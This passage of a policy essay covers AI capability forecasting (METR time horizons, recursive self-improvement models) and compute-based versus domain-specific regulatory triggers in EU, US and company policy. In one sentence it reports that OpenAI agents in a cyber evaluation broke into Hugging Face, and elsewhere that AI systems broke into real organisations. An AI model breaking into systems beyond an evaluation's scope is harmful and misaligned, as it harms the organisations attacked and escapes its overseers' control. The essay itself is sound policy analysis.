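METR's average value of $\beta$ is about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is only 24 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives 36 seconds, although METR warns that nobody can measure such a horizon accurately with the present tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* also stresses how much the horizon depends on the reliability required. The date when AI can do a month's work therefore depends on how often the AI is allowed to fail.

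Even in software, the length of a task only partly predicts its difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times had no more background in the project than a new hire.

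In July 2025, METR extended the measure to other fields using nine existing benchmarks. The results in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) differ greatly between fields:

| Field | 50% time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
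| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

If the horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter and both horizons double every four months, computer use lags by just under two years, which is about what METR found. The lag stays constant as long as both horizons double at the same rate.

Different rates of improvement cause much larger gaps. If two abilities both have a one-hour horizon today, each horizon must double about 7.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That takes under two years if the horizon doubles every 3 months, and over twelve years if it doubles every 20 months.

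METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which somewhat supports the view that everything is improving. But it had few examples of fields with short horizons, and for several benchmarks it had only total scores, so it had to assume that $\beta$ was 0.6. It also notes that the tests barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

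The results date from early 2025, and models have since become better at using computers. By August 2026, the best models scored about as well as skilled generalists on agentic tasks in the four-ability index. The index has few human scores for these tasks, and one of them comes from OSWorld, a test that METR had used.

The time horizon can't serve as a common scale for every ability. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that wouldn't mean the model could do two days of work, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video.

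METR concludes that the date when AI automates its own research, or the whole economy, will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. The time horizon for software tasks can't be used to predict that date. It is also reaching the limit of what METR's tests can measure, since METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

### One capability variable for AI research

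Many forecasts assume that AI will soon speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop: more capable AI helps find better algorithms, which make training more efficient, which in turn produces more capable AI.

Their baseline model treats capability as a single variable, $C$, which covers both skill at improving algorithms and usefulness to the wider economy. With one variable, they can use an existing index to make a rough estimate of how strong the loop is. The progress becomes self-sustaining when

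$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because they estimate that both roughly triple each year.
- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort increases when capability rises.
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. Measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, it is about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.

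For progress to sustain itself, each extra index point has to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. That is below 15%, so on this estimate progress was not yet self-sustaining, and the researchers consider the fourfold figure too high. But they also think that the gain per point is increasing.

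To make research skill a separate variable, the forecasters would need a score for it for every model, and they say the published tests are hard to put on a common scale. Until someone solves this, a general index is a reasonable substitute if research skill rises in step with other capabilities.

If it doesn't, the 9% could be misleading. One model might gain an index point by getting better at reading images, and another by getting better at designing experiments. The first would add almost nothing to research productivity, and the second might add far more than 15%. An average over 16 past points would be a poor estimate of either effect.

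Cunningham and colleagues therefore also try a model with two capabilities, a "narrow" one that helps improve algorithms and a "broad" one that produces economic value. The condition for the loop depends only on the narrow capability, so AI research could accelerate while most other abilities improved slowly. They think this is more likely in the near term than everything accelerating, because a program can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, and few other jobs offer such quick feedback.

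The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training has two necessary parts with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both parts start with an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient but can't improve the first, overall efficiency rises to 0.91, and even unlimited progress on the second part would raise it only to 1. Cunningham and colleagues call a rise like this a growth spurt. A forecaster who uses a single capability variable could mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration and predict AGI much too early.

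### Whether AGI is a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the search for a date. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. They compare AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and affected the world at once. In their view, people could doubt whether a system had passed a threshold for AGI, and passing it would have no immediate effect.

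They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- **Impact on the world**, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. This depends on laws, products and how firms organise their work, so nobody can test it in a laboratory.
- **Internal workings**, such as whether a system really understands causes. Researchers can't observe this well, and systems can pass behavioural tests without it.
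- **Behaviour in controlled tests**, usually benchmarks. Developers can raise the scores without making a system useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, because firms have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise, as they did with electricity. They also separate capability from power, which is what people allow a system to do. Two companies with the same model face very different risks if only one lets the model move money without approval.

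Their argument is convincing when applied to announcements. The Metaculus questions show the difficulty, even though both list specific tests. When Metaculus showed a median of September 2027 for weakly general AI, the forecast range started on 23 September 2026, which was already about a month in the past. Some forecasters may think an existing system qualifies and nobody has run the right tests, though others may not have updated their forecasts.

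The claim about slow adoption is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early warning systems for it. But they note that AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it, so a date for AGI is a poor warning of it.

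A rough date can still help people plan, even if they can't identify the exact day AGI arrives. Safeguards and institutions take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues expect a rapid acceleration to leave less time for both. A government that needs four years to set up a testing agency should start now if it expects the relevant systems around 2030, but can wait if it expects them around 2050.

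Planners need a forecast of the specific ability their decision depends on. An agency that plans to test whether AI systems can help with cyber attacks would be years late if it waited for AI to outperform every accountant. A medical school deciding how many radiologists to train would learn little from a forecast of when an automated coder will arrive.

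## General and domain-specific triggers in law and company policy

A government regulating powerful AI models has to decide which ones its rules cover. A **general trigger** is a rule that applies once a model passes a threshold on a general measure, such as training compute. A **domain-specific trigger** applies once a model shows a particular ability, such as in biology or cyberattacks. Most laws on advanced models start from training compute, while AI companies mostly tie their safety measures to particular abilities.

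### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that this figure was unchanged as of 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that an amendment that took effect that day postponed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring but left the rules for general-purpose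 models on schedule.

The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the model's kinds of input and output. The Commission also mentions the model's number of users, its access to tools and tests of its capabilities in its answers to common questions. Officials can therefore consider a broader profile of the model, but none of these criteria concerns a specific danger such as help with a pathogen.

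How many models the threshold catches depends on what developers have to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. One is the familiar $6ND$ formula. Another starts from the hardware:

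$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips (not parameters, as in the other formula), $L$ is the time in seconds, $H$ is each chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, and $U$ is the share of that speed the developer achieves.

The compute total includes all of the developer's training from the main pretraining run onwards, including reinforcement learning. It also includes the training of any existing model the developer builds on, and the generation of synthetic data the developer keeps private. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out tests, failed experiments, synthetic data that anyone can download, and the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

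Leaving out the teacher's compute makes a big difference for distilled models, and the Commission's rule for modified models leaves another gap. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even if Qwen's developer had pretrained its 32-billion-parameter model on only a trillion tokens, that threshold would be $6.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. DeepSeek's distillation into that model used less than 5% of the threshold and greatly improved the model's mathematics.

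The same rule is lenient for very large models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator that the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites. A third of this is about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, so another company could use more compute to modify Llama than the Act's threshold for a new model and still not count as the modified model's developer. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, however, and its main criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, so it could decide such a case differently.

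A developer that exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP can try to rebut the presumption with test results, or with forecasts if the model isn't finished. The developer has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count toward the rebuttal, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The Commission also says that "high-impact capabilities" is not a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model as good as GPT-4 would have met the standard in 2023, but a developer releasing one now could argue that it is far behind the leaders. A moving standard makes sense for monitoring the most advanced models, but it is a poor way to deal with a specific danger, because a model that can really help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

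*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's compute threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission hadn't committed to one, although *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Work on the criteria for systemic risk is a low priority on the same list. If the Commission follows the list, the threshold may change before the EU has a better way to identify dangerous models.

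### American thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

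The lower threshold was a compromise between the two kinds of trigger. It applied to one field of concern, but it depended on how much compute a developer had used rather than on what the model could do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, all of these developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenues over $500 million have further duties. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe.

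California uses compute to decide which models its law covers and revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. Those companies then write their own domain-specific triggers. The state doesn't have to define a dangerous level of skill in biology, but two companies with equally dangerous models can set different thresholds and both comply.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators first passed covered models that had used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from them for more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and gave it the same $500 million revenue threshold. The original distillation clause shows that a law can keep compute as its main trigger and still cover models that gain their abilities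 from a covered model. The EU's counting rules do not extend coverage in this way.

### How company policies changed

AI companies' safety policies describe which abilities would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High level in one of these fields, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for several fields, and its tests have lower alert levels meant to warn before a model reaches one.

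Early versions of these policies also used a general trigger, though only to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first version aimed for a sixfold one.

If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, it quadruples about every five months, because $\ln 30 / \ln 4 \approx 2.5$. A rule that requires tests after each fourfold increase would therefore require them that often. But effective compute depends on the test used to measure it. Anthropic's rule would have required five rounds of testing for Google's Minerva if Google had measured the model's gain on one mathematics test, and one round if it had used another.

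In 2024, Anthropic narrowed the rule to a fourfold increase in fields relevant to the risks, and added a round of tests after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. It replaced that policy in February 2026 with one built around published risk reports and a roadmap for safety work. Anthropic still judges models against thresholds in particular fields, such as biology and chemistry.

### The case for counting compute

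Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI policy researchers, make the best-known case for general triggers in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve attention. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it easily, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse.

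Developers can also estimate their compute before training starts, because they reserve chips months in advance. The Commission relies on this when it asks developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Tests cannot provide a warning this early because there is no model to test before training starts.

Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip with a maximum speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, running at half that speed. At this rate, $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour, reaching the EU's threshold costs about $11 million and reaching California's costs about $110 million.

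Finally, a general trigger doesn't require a list of dangers. Suppose that models become able to manipulate financial markets in a way that nobody has considered. A law that lists only biology and cybersecurity would not cover this. A law that requires broad testing of every model above a certain size would at least oblige someone to examine the model, though whether they find the ability depends on whether they think to look for it.

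Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for danger and argue that it shouldn't by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Many objections to compute thresholds are objections to using compute alone to choose safeguards.

### Hooker and Ord

The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects much of even the more modest case. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. She also objects that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. When she wrote, no deployed model had reached the American order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, which she took as a sign that its drafters were worried about hypothetical models and not about harms from existing ones.

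One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. Based on their published sizes and training data, training Falcon took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and training Llama took about $7 \times 10^{23}$, less than a fifth as much.

Hooker recommends thresholds that move as models change, and measures of risk that combine compute with other information. A moving threshold would account for general progress in efficiency, but not for the difference between Falcon and Llama, because any compute threshold that covers Llama also covers Falcon.

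Her objection to preparing for hypothetical models looks weaker in hindsight. In 2026, AI companies declared that their models had reached cyber thresholds, and AI systems broke into real organisations, so a government that began preparing in 2023 was not too early. But this doesn't show that compute was the right thing to measure.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that thresholds on training compute will stop working if developers get most of their gains by letting models compute for longer when people use them. Neither the EU nor California counts that computation. A developer could stop training just below the threshold, and a user could get the missing performance later by paying for more computation.

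With DeepMind's AlphaCode, generating more candidate programs made up for about 100 times less training compute. This trade-off doesn't hold for every task, but where it does, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP could do the work of one trained with $10^{26}$. The user has to pay for the extra computation each time. Someone planning a single serious attack might accept that expense, even if it would be far too high for a company answering millions of questions.

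Ord is less sure about inference that companies use during training, for example to generate better training data. The Commission's rules partly address this by requiring developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If most growth in inference happens this way inside companies, the EU's threshold may remain more useful than the AlphaCode example suggests.

### The errors on real models

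The table compares four models with the thresholds, whether or not each rule was in force when the model came out. The figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate. The figure for Evo 2, the DNA model, follows from its 40 billion parameters and roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU, $10^{25}$ | California, $10^{26}$ | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Above | Below | Below |
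| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Above | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Below | Below | Below |
| Evo 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ | Not covered | Below | Above the biology threshold |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train and Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, although Llama performed comparably or worse. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, those hours come to $5.0 \times 10^{24}$ and $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Both estimates are higher than the figures in the table, probably because the chips ran at less than half their maximum speed, but both methods put the two models on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

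(The $6ND$ formula needs some care here. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of its network for each token. A developer who put in all 671 billion parameters would get $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.)

The comparison with GPT-4 counts even more against a fixed threshold. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which had used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4. R1 did far better on graduate-level science questions than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after GPT-4. R1's total compute would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP only if its reinforcement learning had used twice as much compute as the pretraining. So the EU's presumption covers GPT-4 but not the stronger R1, which would be covered only if the Commission designated it.

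Lowering the threshold to $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, but also Falcon 180B, which was already outdated when DeepSeek-V3 came out. Raising it to $10^{26}$ would exempt both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B and still not cover R1.

Evo 2 falls outside the Commission's rules for a different reason. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Chess and weather models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP are among their examples of models the rules don't cover. A DNA model would be excluded in the same way, even with a hundred times Evo 2's compute. The Commission couldn't designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

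The 2023 order would have covered Evo 2, but this doesn't mean that the model was dangerous. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. A compute threshold for biological models can't distinguish Evo 2 from a model trained on those viruses.

### What domain-specific triggers get right and miss

A test of a dangerous ability avoids many of these errors because it measures that ability directly. A rule based on a test for building exploits would cover a small model that passes, however little compute it used, but not a very large one that fails. Domain-specific triggers also give developers a reason to leave a dangerous ability out, for example by filtering the training data as in *Deep Ignorance*. Under a compute threshold, filtering wouldn't change whether the model is covered.

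The main drawback is that developers can test a model only once it exists, and by then it may already be able to do harm. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Testing weaker versions during training, with alert levels set below the real threshold, reduces this problem but doesn't help much if an ability improves suddenly.

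Lists of dangers also leave things out. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but its 2025 version does not. Google DeepMind, with access to much the same research, added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Training that makes a model far more persuasive would not trigger any new duty for a developer following OpenAI's 2025 list.

A test can also understate what a model can do. In the Lyptus Research study, GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber time horizon more than tripled with a larger token budget, and the model would have exceeded a five-hour threshold only with that larger budget. A company that wants to release a model has little commercial reason to look for the test setting that would block the release.

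Testing also requires skilled people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. If tens of models pass the threshold in a year, a team of that size can't examine each of them closely in every domain. The Commission also expects outside testers to use inconsistent methods at first, because the field is still developing.

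For now, much of the system depends on what developers report about themselves. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter asking the EU to develop the ability to verify both compute figures and test results. Compute should be easier to verify, because chips leave records of their use, while checking a test result may mean running the test again.

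### Compute first, tests second

A two-stage design uses compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler favour this design, and the EU's rules largely follow it. The developer of a model above the compute threshold has to assess how risky the model is and respond in proportion. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically require a particular safeguard against biological misuse.

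The design misses a dangerous model if either stage fails. If $s$ is the share of dangerous models above the threshold, and $t$ is the share of those that the tests recognise, then

$$\text{share caught} = s \times t$$

Suppose developers release 20 dangerous models in a year, 18 of them above the threshold, and the tests detect 80% of the dangerous models examined. Regulators would catch about 14. Perfect tests would raise this to 18, while lowering the threshold to include all 20 would raise it only to 16 and would also require testing many harmless models. With these numbers, improving the tests helps more than lowering the threshold. If more dangerous models came from distillation or specialised training, the share above the threshold, $s$, would fall, and lowering the threshold could become the better option.

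Rules can miss fewer dangerous models if they include a second way to cover them. The EU's power to designate models is one example, since scientists who discover a dangerous small model can alert the Commission. But someone has to notice the model first, and the Commission can't use this power on models that aren't general-purpose. The biological threshold in the 2023 order would fit well into a two-stage system, because models like Evo 2 would go to specialists for testing without being presumed dangerous.

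### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the main rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, not to single models or uses. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development passing a certain amount.

A rule triggered by a company's spending suits risks that don't come from a single finished model. A company may use an unreleased system for its own research, combine several models into one product, or fail to protect its training methods from theft. A regulator could examine the company's security and its decisions about all of these. The rule would also still work if developers shifted from training compute to inference compute, since leading by either method requires heavy spending.

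Spending is probably a better measure than revenue for this purpose. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train a leading model and still fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold. A large retailer with a small AI team could far exceed a revenue threshold, which is one reason California's applies only to developers of frontier models.

Company-based rules work poorly when a dangerous model can be made with little money. A small firm that distils a leading model or removes its safeguards would not be covered, and neither, perhaps, would a non-profit laboratory that trains a specialised biological model. A law could keep a separate trigger for these cases, but it would then again need a way to identify dangerous models.

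### What the designs assume about capability

These triggers need different parts of the single-quantity view:

| Trigger | Ordering claim | Measurement claim | Prediction claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | No | Yes | If developers adapt to the rule |
| Tests after each fourfold rise in effective compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | If developers adapt to the rule |
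| Test of one ability | Only within that field | No | Only within that field | No |
| Compute first, then tests | In a weak form | No | In a weak form | If developers adapt to the rule |
| Company spending | No | No | No | No |

A fixed threshold doesn't require equal units. If the EU replaced FLOP with the logarithm of FLOP, the same models would be above the corresponding threshold. Anthropic's old testing schedule, however, depended on something like equal units, because it was based on a fourfold increase being small enough to be safe at any scale. If one fourfold increase adds much more dangerous ability than another, the tests may come too late.

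Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, comes close to claiming that thresholds predict risk. It says they should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A weaker predictor is enough in a two-stage design, where the threshold only decides which models are tested. Any number of harmless models can be above the threshold, as long as testers have the capacity to examine them and few dangerous models are below it.

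Prediction doesn't normally require a common cause, but a law changes what people do. An insurer can use engine size to predict accidents even if reckless drivers simply prefer large engines. A ban on large engines would prevent few accidents, because the same drivers would buy small ones and drive just as badly. Similarly, a compute threshold could work well until developers start using distillation or inference to stay below it. After that, it works only to the extent that reducing training compute makes a model less dangerous.

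Domain-specific triggers are meant to avoid relying on biology and cyber skills rising together. But "cyber" can itself be too broad a domain, since finding weaknesses and building exploits may not improve together either. A trigger based on one average cyber score would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Company-based rules don't depend on any of the four claims about models. They make sense even in the contingent world, where scores rise together because rich developers pay for every ability separately. They rest on an assumption about the industry, that the companies that spend the most produce the most dangerous models. Cheap copying could make that assumption false even if capability were a single quantity.
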